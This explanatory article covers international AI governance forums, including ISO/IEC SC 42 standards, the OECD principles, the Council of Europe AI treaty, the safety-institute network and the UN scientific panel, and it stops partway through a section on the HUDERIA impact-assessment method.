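# International forums for AI governance: standards bodies, treaties, a scientific panel and the network of AI safety institutes

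## What international AI forums are for, and which ones exist

International AI forums are standing bodies and processes in which governments, or experts from several countries, work together on rules for artificial intelligence, facts about it or ways to test it. The oldest of the main ones is a joint committee on AI that the two leading international standards organisations set up in 2017. Governments have since added shared principles, a treaty, a reporting scheme for companies, a network of testing institutes and, most recently, a United Nations scientific panel and a debate among all UN member states. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning that several overlapping institutions govern one subject and none is in charge of the others.

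### Why national law falls short

A government can regulate the AI systems that companies sell on its territory, but it usually has little control over the places where they are developed. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries, according to UN panel findings summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most governments are therefore writing rules for products whose makers they cannot easily inspect.

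Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that passes it, because people can use AI products across borders and accidents and misuse in one country can affect others. Their examples were systems that help someone reinvent a dangerous chemical or write malware that keeps changing its form. A strict law in one country does not stop a developer in another from releasing a system with the same capability. Rivalry between countries was another concern. Governments already hear that regulation will weaken their competitive position, and Ho and colleagues expected that pressure to grow as the technology improved.

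International forums can also help reduce the cost to companies of complying with different national rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may volunteer to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release; the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The European Union has a binding AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect that August, though EU legislators delayed its obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. A company that sells in both markets has to follow two approaches on two timetables, and may decide that a third country with its own rules is not worth the trouble. Officials call the remedy interoperability, meaning the degree to which a company can meet different countries' requirements without doing the work twice. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the trade case for it in *Network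 architecture for global AI policy*, arguing that if governments look for risks in similar ways, firms can build responsible products for a global market.

Some governments come to a forum mainly to build capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use AI at all, rather than for protection. Before the UN's first debate on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

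### Five jobs a forum can do

Ho and colleagues sorted the possible work of international bodies into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms and standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The list is now mostly of historical interest, as a record of what was missing in 2023. At that time, they could match existing international efforts to only three of the eight functions, and one of those efforts was a set of export controls against China. They found little implementation support, oversight or certification.

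Governments have since filled some of the gaps, and the forums are easier to sort by what they do. A forum can establish facts, agree on norms, write technical requirements, bind states or test systems.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has the job of establishing facts. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026, and they published a first report that July. They found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

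A norm is a statement of how states or companies ought to behave. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first set of AI norms agreed between governments. Under one of the principles, as ministers revised them in 2024, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle does not specify how quickly the shutdown must work, who may order it or who checks that it works.

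Engineers take up such questions when they write technical requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It also advises their other committees and has a joint working group with ISO's health-informatics committee on AI in that field. A hospital that buys diagnostic software from a foreign maker can then cite a published standard in the contract, which is much easier than examining the maker's methods itself.

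Governments need a treaty to bind states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened one, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for signature in September 2024. One duty the Council of Europe lists is to notify people when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

Most testing happens inside national institutes. In May 2026, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. International work aims to make such results comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) completed its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*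 (2026) describes what the guidance covers, including the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Institutes that use different settings or criteria can get different scores for the same model.

These jobs do not exactly match the older list. Ho and colleagues treated norms and standards as one function, but diplomats negotiate norms and engineers draft most standards, at different speeds. Their list did not include legal force, presumably because a treaty could serve any of the eight functions. Two functions still lie mostly outside the forums, because companies build frontier AI and individual governments control chip exports.

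### Soft law, treaties, standards and frontier models

Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that states or companies accept without legal obligation. The OECD AI Principles are a clear example, because the OECD adopted them as a recommendation rather than a decision, which would have bound every member that did not abstain. In the background text to *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD explains that its recommendations are not legally binding but "represent a political commitment", and that governments are expected to do their best to carry them out.

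When a government signs a treaty, it shows that it supports the text and means to consider joining. It agrees to be legally bound later, when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Even then, the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The Framework Convention needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Under Council of Europe rules, it then enters into force at the start of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The EU ratified in May 2026 but is not a Council of Europe member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force in April 2027.

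In engineering, a standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, definitions or methods for a product or process. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Checking that a product or organisation meets a standard or a law is called conformity assessment, and either the maker or an outside body may do it. The OECD's AI Principles are soft law and contain no technical specifications, although the OECD describes them as the "first intergovernmental standard on AI".

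A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The definition is meant to shift, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Governments do not share a legal threshold. The American executive order of June 2026 sets up a process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", but other governments can hardly copy it because it is classified.

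### The main forums in late 2026

| Forum | Founded | Members | Main output | Does it bind? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 2017 | National standards bodies | Technical standards | No, unless a law or contract requires them | Yes; holds the secretariat | Yes |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | 38 OECD members and 10 other states (mid-2025) | Five principles, five policy recommendations | No | Yes | No, but endorsed the related G20 principles |
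| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 2020; joined with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | 46 countries and the EU | Expert studies and policy advice | No | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima Process | 2023 | The G7 | Guiding principles, code of conduct, company reporting | No | Yes | No |
| Framework Convention | Opened for signature in 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Treaty | Not yet in force | Signed, not ratified | No |
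| The Network | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on evaluating models | No | Yes | No |
| UN Panel | 2025; experts appointed in 2026 | 40 experts | Annual scientific report | No | Experts do not represent states | Experts do not represent states |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025; first met in July 2026 | All 193 UN member states | Debate among governments and others | No | Yes, at working level | Yes |
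| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed in July 2026 | 29 founding states | Founding agreement | No AI rules so far | No | Yes |

None of these forums yet binds a state to a rule about AI. The treaty comes closest. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, the same total that the Council of Europe (2026) gave when Albania signed in June. Kerry and colleagues wrongly wrote in February 2025 that all 46 Council of Europe members and 36 others had signed.

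The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the largest machines' computing power, but they are both members of only two of the nine forums, SC 42 and the Global Dialogue. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, and the committee's ISO page lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Governments are the members of the Global Dialogue. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Dialogue's first session, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

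Names and memberships have moved quickly. The Network was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members dropped "safety" from the title and, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, made Britain the coordinator. The United States stayed in; NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the Network to advocate for American interests. GPAI admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia in February 2026, which brought it to the 46 countries on the list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. (In EU law the same four letters often stand for "general-purpose AI", which has nothing to do with the partnership.)

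The newest organisation is China's own, WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua describes WAICO's aims broadly, as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips and minerals with 24 signatories, including the United States itself. Pax Silica is more industrial policy than AI governance, but the two compete for the time of some of the same governments and officials.

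### Where the experts part

Advocates of technical standards think detailed requirements that companies can build into their products will change more than declarations will. Those who favour treaties want legal duties that outlast a change of government or a company's change of mind. Supporters of the OECD, GPAI and the Hiroshima Process would start with the governments that already agree and let others join later. The people behind the UN Panel think shared evidence has to come first, because governments that dispute the facts will not agree on rules. Proponents of the testing network would start with measurement, because they think nobody can enforce a limit on a capability without a reliable way to measure it.

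Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a central body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues prefer many linked forums, which they expect to adapt faster and to keep working if any one of them fails.

Four disputes divide these camps:

- whether an agreement has to be legally binding to change what states and companies do;
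- whether a forum open to every country can move fast enough to keep up with AI;
- whether any of this can work while the United States and China are at odds;
- whether one body should coordinate the rest.

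## The case for technical standards: ISO and IEC

Two governments can endorse the principle that AI should be robust and mean different things by it. Supporters of technical standards want texts detailed enough for an auditor to check a company against them. CEN-CENELEC, the paired European bodies that draft standards for the EU's AI Act, wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that such standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, they told consumers that legal requirements would become "practical processes which can be verified".

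Standards also apply across legal systems more easily than laws do. A Brazilian and a German company can follow the same test method even though their courts and regulators differ, and a buyer in a third country can ask both for the results. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, added that a shared standard gives the people who evaluate AI models a common baseline.

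The political argument is about who sits on the committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, listed China, Russia and the United States among its members when it met in São Paulo in May 2026. Each national delegation has one vote. Fort contrasted this with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also writes AI standards. Critics accuse the ITU of letting through weak or politically motivated proposals, and several large American companies have stopped taking part in its work.

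SC 42 has been productive. In December 2020 ISO counted 6 published standards, 31 participating members and 16 observers. By August 2024, according to Fort, SC 42 had 31 standards, 39 participating members and 26 observers. The standards shop iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, listed 45 published standards in April 2026. Many of the early ones define terms or describe general practice, and Fort found few written specifically for frontier models.

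### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. SC 42 took it through the same stages as other ISO standards.

A member proposes a project, and the committee's members vote on whether to start work. If they approve it, experts in a working group write a first draft. The members then comment on a committee draft, which may go back to the working group for changes.

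National standards bodies then show the draft to companies, officials and anyone else interested in their own countries. In Britain, anyone with a free account could read the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and comment on it until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. Each national body uses the comments it receives to decide its vote in a 12-week ballot. Under ISO rules, which exclude abstentions from the count, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

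Therefore, no country has a veto. SC 42 had 39 participating members in 2024. If all of them voted and nobody else did, it would take ten votes against to stop a draft, so the United States and China together could not stop one without other members.

The last vote is a two-month yes-or-no ballot on the final text, which the committee can skip if every member approves the draft at the earlier 12-week ballot. An older ISO planning sheet allows three years for a whole project by default, or two on an accelerated track. ISO released the 51-page final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2023 and published the standard on 18 December, almost a year after the British comment period closed.

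### What a certified company has shown

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate hires an independent certification body, whose auditors read its documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether staff follow the written procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size, according to the catalogue entry in Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). A bank that buys a chatbot can hold the same certificate as the company that trained the underlying model. An annex lists possible objectives, such as privacy, safety and robustness, and sources of risk, such as a high level of automation.

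A certified company has shown that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks by a set method, keeps records and corrects faults it finds. This is useful to customers, because a firm without such procedures may not even know which AI systems it runs. But the standard does not set a threshold that a model must meet. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, its certificate is evidence that it has a procedure for looking for bias, but not that the software ranks men and women fairly. Two developers with identical certificates may also accept very different levels of risk, since each decides how much risk is tolerable.

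### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have written only the "essential requirements" into many product laws and left the technical detail to the European standards bodies. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. The public can then comment on each draft, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

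Publication creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance some other way, but most would presumably rather follow the standard than have to make their own case. Member states and the European Parliament can object after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

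The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable. The two texts differ in how they define risk and in what the management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people who have no connection with the company. A firm could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well without addressing the harms the Act covers.

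This counts against the claim that standards cross legal systems, since one of the world's largest markets rejected SC 42's main management standard for the purpose it seemed designed to serve. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, instead. The international standard is still useful in Europe, however. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary European standard in 2026, and *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system onto the Act's obligations.

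International standards can also gain legal force through trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other governments can rebut that presumption. A country that writes its own AI requirements for medical devices may therefore have to explain why an ISO standard would be unsuitable.

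The pressure is real but limited. Governments can invoke the exception, and the Commission's reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 is the sort of argument the exception allows. The agreement also covers goods but not services, so it fits an AI system inside a scanner or a car much better than a model that customers use over the internet.

### The European delay

JTC 21 took five years from its founding to approve its first standard for the AI Act. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the Act had passed, and sent an amended request in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

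EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025, and the national bodies' vote closed in June 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers the provider's quality management, so it too is mainly about how a company works. CEN-CENELEC described it as one of the first building blocks and said other standards will support areas including risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

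By then EU legislators had passed the 16-month deferral. It runs to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in hiring and law enforcement, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Other high-risk duties do not apply until August 2028. In the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They also blamed national governments for being late to set up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements the Act needs.

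So the committee was only one of the causes, but the episode shows a drawback of the European method. Once companies depend on a standard to comply with a law, a slow committee can delay the law. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards fail to appear or fall short. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning to do so and preferred to consider guidance.

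Speed is a problem at SC 42 as well. At the pace the UN Panel reported, the length of the software tasks an AI agent can handle would double between five and nine times during a normal three-year project. ISO committees then typically revise a standard only every five years, though Fort noted that they can start earlier.

Defenders can fairly answer that a management standard ages slowly, because a duty to assess risks before release applies to next year's model as well as this year's. For the same reason, such a standard contains little about any particular model. A standard that set test methods and thresholds for dangerous capabilities would give buyers and regulators far more information, but it would need revising much more often.

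### Who can read the texts, and who writes them

ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges at least €149.80 even for the draft of EN 18286. These prices hardly matter to a company seeking a certificate, but they matter more to a journalist or small charity that wants to know what the certificate means and may need a dozen related standards to find out. The standards bodies rely on this income, which helps keep them independent of governments.

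In March 2024 Europe's highest court weakened the paywall by ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such a standard, but only after the Official Journal has published a reference to it. On that reasoning, EN 18286 has been open to requests since October 2026, but ISO/IEC 42001 has not, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

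Drafting remains much less open. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under a code of conduct, participants may not reveal who other members work for without those members' consent.

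The Commission replied that a survey launched in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This weakens the charge that industry dominates the committee but does not refute it. The Commission has no official figures, and outsiders cannot check the survey against a list of affiliations. Experts counted as independent may also have industry clients, and a headcount does not show who has the time to write the drafts.

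Its stronger argument is that writing these standards takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether, but publishing participants' affiliations would not. The Commission objects to publishing them because of the standards bodies' business model and their right to run their own affairs.

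Public-interest groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the European consumer body, has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only on AI. They still list the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties.

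The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her office found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

Poorer countries face a similar problem at SC 42. Brazil and India take part, and a small country's vote counts as much as an American one. But a country has more influence if it joins the working group at the start than if it only votes at the end, and joining requires engineers whom an employer or a government can spare for years. ISO rules provide for "twinning" partnerships between two national bodies to build capacity. Twinning can teach a new member the procedure, but it does not create a local AI industry with experts to send.

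### Can engineers write human rights into a standard?

The hardest dispute is over what belongs in a technical standard. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and leaves much of the detail to standards. Engineers writing a standard for cranes can work from loads and breaking points, but for software that screens job applicants, someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap between them is tolerable.

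One side wants the standard to cover matters such as discrimination. If the drafters leave discrimination out, or reduce it to a vague duty to "consider" bias, a company can gain the presumption of conformity without doing much to address it. This is presumably part of why Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights take part in JTC 21. ISO lists a comparable group, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as a partner of SC 42 at working-group level.

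Critics doubt that a private committee should make these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the people who draft them should follow public rules on openness and balance. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho called the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

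The Commission responds that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect, and that elected bodies can object afterwards. It can refuse a standard but may not dictate the technical content. Under its checklist for reviewers, a standard should also avoid interpreting the law. This is hard to do for fundamental rights, because any threshold for acceptable bias is an interpretation of what the law against discrimination requires. It would be better for legislators or courts to set the threshold and for engineers to specify how to measure it.

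The difficulty is greater at SC 42 because its members include governments with sharply opposed views on surveillance and free expression, and they share no legislature or court that could settle the threshold. This broad membership makes the committee attractive for work on terminology and test methods, but a poor place to define a right.

### Letting safety institutes supply the drafts

Fort's 2024 paper proposed a way to develop standards faster and with more technical expertise without abandoning SC 42. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have technical staff and ties with one another, and they can bring companies and researchers together. As public bodies, they also do not depend on income from selling standards. Fort proposed three arrangements, which could run side by side, and rated each on speed, legitimacy and technical expertise.

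| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
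| All SC 42 members, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

In the first arrangement, like-minded institutes would agree on standards among themselves and could later submit them to SC 42 for adoption as international standards. Fort expected other countries to copy some of these standards even before then, especially if the participating governments made them binding. China might reject them as the work of a club of rich countries, and established standards bodies might resent the competition.

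The second would look for a safety baseline that both leading powers accept. Fort saw American suspicion of China's role in standard-setting as the main obstacle, and thought China might refuse to join a group made up mostly of American allies. Talks between only the two countries would avoid that problem, but would probably be held in private, without civil society or other countries.

Under the third, institutes would work inside the existing system. Each country has a single member body in ISO, so an institute would advise that body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group. The national bodies are generalists that collect domestic views, and Fort feared that companies would fill the gap in their knowledge. An institute could give them technical advice without having a commercial interest.

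The ratings are Fort's own judgements, unsupported by data. Interpretability, meaning methods for working out what happens inside a model, is an odd example, because the paper itself cites an American government plan that placed it among subjects needing more basic science before standardisation. Fort also acknowledged that most institutes lacked the mandate and staff for standards work in 2024.

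The proposal to supply drafts is more convincing. SC 42's two formal ballots take up about five months of the default three-year schedule. Drafting and settling comments take up much of the rest, and a tested text from the institutes could shorten that part considerably. The Network's guidance on evaluating models is an obvious candidate. It would still need votes from countries that did not help write it, so the institutes should show them the draft before submitting it.

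## The case for binding treaties: the Council of Europe convention and proposed safety treaties

A company can stop following a voluntary standard, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Advocates of treaties want commitments that are harder to undo. A state that ratifies a treaty has obligations to the other parties, whoever wins its next election. It has to meet them, usually by passing or keeping domestic laws, which can give people a way to complain when an AI system harms them.

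Treaties are not permanent either. Any party can leave the Framework Convention by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and its obligations end three to four months later. But a government has to do this openly, and the laws earlier governments passed to comply remain until parliament repeals them.

### Why the treaty is so general

The Council of Europe's governments began studying an AI treaty in 2019, and an expert committee reported on the options in December 2020. These included an ordinary convention, with concrete duties and rights for individuals, and a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to apply them. The committee saw three arguments for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. *Council of Europe Framework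 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces the drafting through the published documents.

The EU and 11 observer states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, joined the negotiations. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part. But the states settled contentious points in closed drafting sessions, and their positions remain secret.

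Early drafts gave people affected by an AI system the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with AI. Negotiators removed most of this in July 2023, and the final text contains none of it as an individual right. Civil society groups complained that American involvement had weakened the safeguards. Stoyanova points out that the secrecy of the negotiations makes it difficult to document which state asked for what.

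### What states have to do

Many of the duties in the Framework Convention say that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures of some kind. The word "maintain" means that a country whose existing laws already meet a duty need not pass new ones. Administrative guidance can also count as a measure. The Council of Europe states in its explanatory report that the treaty is meant to make sure states apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

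The Council of Europe convention first sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The wording weakens towards the end of the list. States must "ensure accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, but they have to promote reliability only "as appropriate". On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on them to set up supervised environments for testing new systems.

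The articles on remedies are more specific. Suppose a city uses software to decide who receives housing benefit, and the software turns down a woman's claim. Her state must have measures in place so that the city documents how it uses the system, gives her enough information to contest the decision and lets her complain to a competent authority. These duties apply only to systems that could "significantly affect human rights" and to decisions that those systems made or "substantially informed". Each state interprets those phrases for itself, in line with its other legal obligations.

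She would take her complaint to a national authority or court, because the treaty has no international body that hears individuals. If she lives in a Council of Europe country, she may eventually be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but people in Canada, Japan or the United States would not have this option. The Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, and Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to help it develop human rights standards. This may be the AI treaty's most important effect in Europe, because its own institutions, unlike the Court, cannot find a state in violation.

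States must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This work must continue throughout a system's life and be documented. Where appropriate, states should require developers to test a system before its first use and again after any significant change. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty has no list of high-risk uses. Stoyanova argues that this is because the treaty is more general, and that it does not necessarily make the obligations weaker. A state must also assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, but it may conclude that none do.

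Each party needs at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance. A party can give this job to an existing institution, such as a data protection authority. This may be the provision that costs governments the most, because regulators need engineers to do much of the checking.

The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, and each must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. If the treaty entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and help settle disputes, but it has no power to inspect or penalise a country. The Secretary General convenes it whenever necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks. A new steering committee, CDNET, has been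 custodian of the treaty since January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

The treaty permits only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between the central government and its states or provinces. Governments cannot otherwise exempt themselves from articles they dislike, but the articles leave them so much discretion that few would need to.

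### The choice over private companies

Article 3 sets out whose activities the treaty covers. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a firm that screens asylum claims under a government contract. For all other private activity, which includes most of what AI developers do, the party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, the remedies and the rules on risk, to companies as well, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

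The Council of Europe accepts in the explanatory report that the second option need not involve legislation and may consist of voluntary measures. A government could therefore point to a code of conduct that its companies have signed, and the binding treaty would then rely on soft law to cover the firms that build most AI systems. The first drafts applied equally to public and private actors. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

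Stoyanova offers a partial defence. The duty to address risks from private actors binds every party, whichever option it chooses, and she compares it to European states' existing duty to protect people from abuses by such actors. She also finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice. On this reading, a government would break the treaty if it relied on a voluntary code that plainly failed to protect people. But the other parties could do little except negotiate or raise the matter at the conference.

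The Dutch Treaty Database had recorded three declarations on this point by late October 2026. Norway and the EU will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU's declaration covers companies and other private bodies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The EU said it would meet this commitment by implementing the AI Act, and added that other EU laws might contribute.

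The treaty therefore changes little for companies in the EU, which had to follow the AI Act anyway. But delays to that law could affect the EU's own compliance with the treaty. If the treaty entered into force in spring 2027, it would bind the EU months before the AI Act's deferred rules on hiring and law enforcement applied in December. Until then, the EU would have to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law to meet its treaty obligations.

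A party may also amend its declaration at any time, so a new government could move from full application to voluntary measures without leaving the treaty. This weakens the claim that treaty commitments survive elections, at least for commitments that cover companies.

### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exemption covers private contractors as well as state agencies. It applies on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

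The Council of Europe reads the treaty's national security exemption narrowly in its explanatory report. The exemption applies only to the extent that an activity concerns national security, so the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. The treaty also covers ordinary police work. It does not cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work.

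Suppose three agencies buy the same facial-recognition software. The treaty applies to a police force that uses it to find burglars. An intelligence service that uses it to follow suspected spies can claim the exemption from the treaty's duties on documentation, testing and oversight, but its surveillance must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate under the human rights treaties its country has joined. An army that uses the software to guard a base is outside the AI treaty altogether.

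Non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe took up the convention's national security clause during drafting. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) started from the premise that the European Convention on Human Rights is the cornerstone of all the Council's work, including its cooperation with countries outside Europe. That convention lets governments restrict some rights for national security, but they have to justify each restriction, and it does not exempt the whole field. It is hard to see why a treaty based on the same standards needed a broader exemption, except to bring more governments in. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described such exclusions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

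The narrow reading would help if someone could enforce it, but no international body decides whether an activity really concerns national security. A government can label a programme as national security, and its own courts and overseers may never learn enough about it to object.

Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention.

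### HUDERIA, a method for assessing impact

A state that has to make public bodies assess the risks of AI needs to tell them how. For this, the Council of Europe offers HUDERIA, a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that negotiated the treaty adopted the general methodology in November 2024. In February 2026 the methodology gained COBRA, a set of practical resources for collecting information about a system and its context.

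BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* lists four components of HUDERIA: context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. A city council that wants software to shortlist job applicants might apply them as follows.

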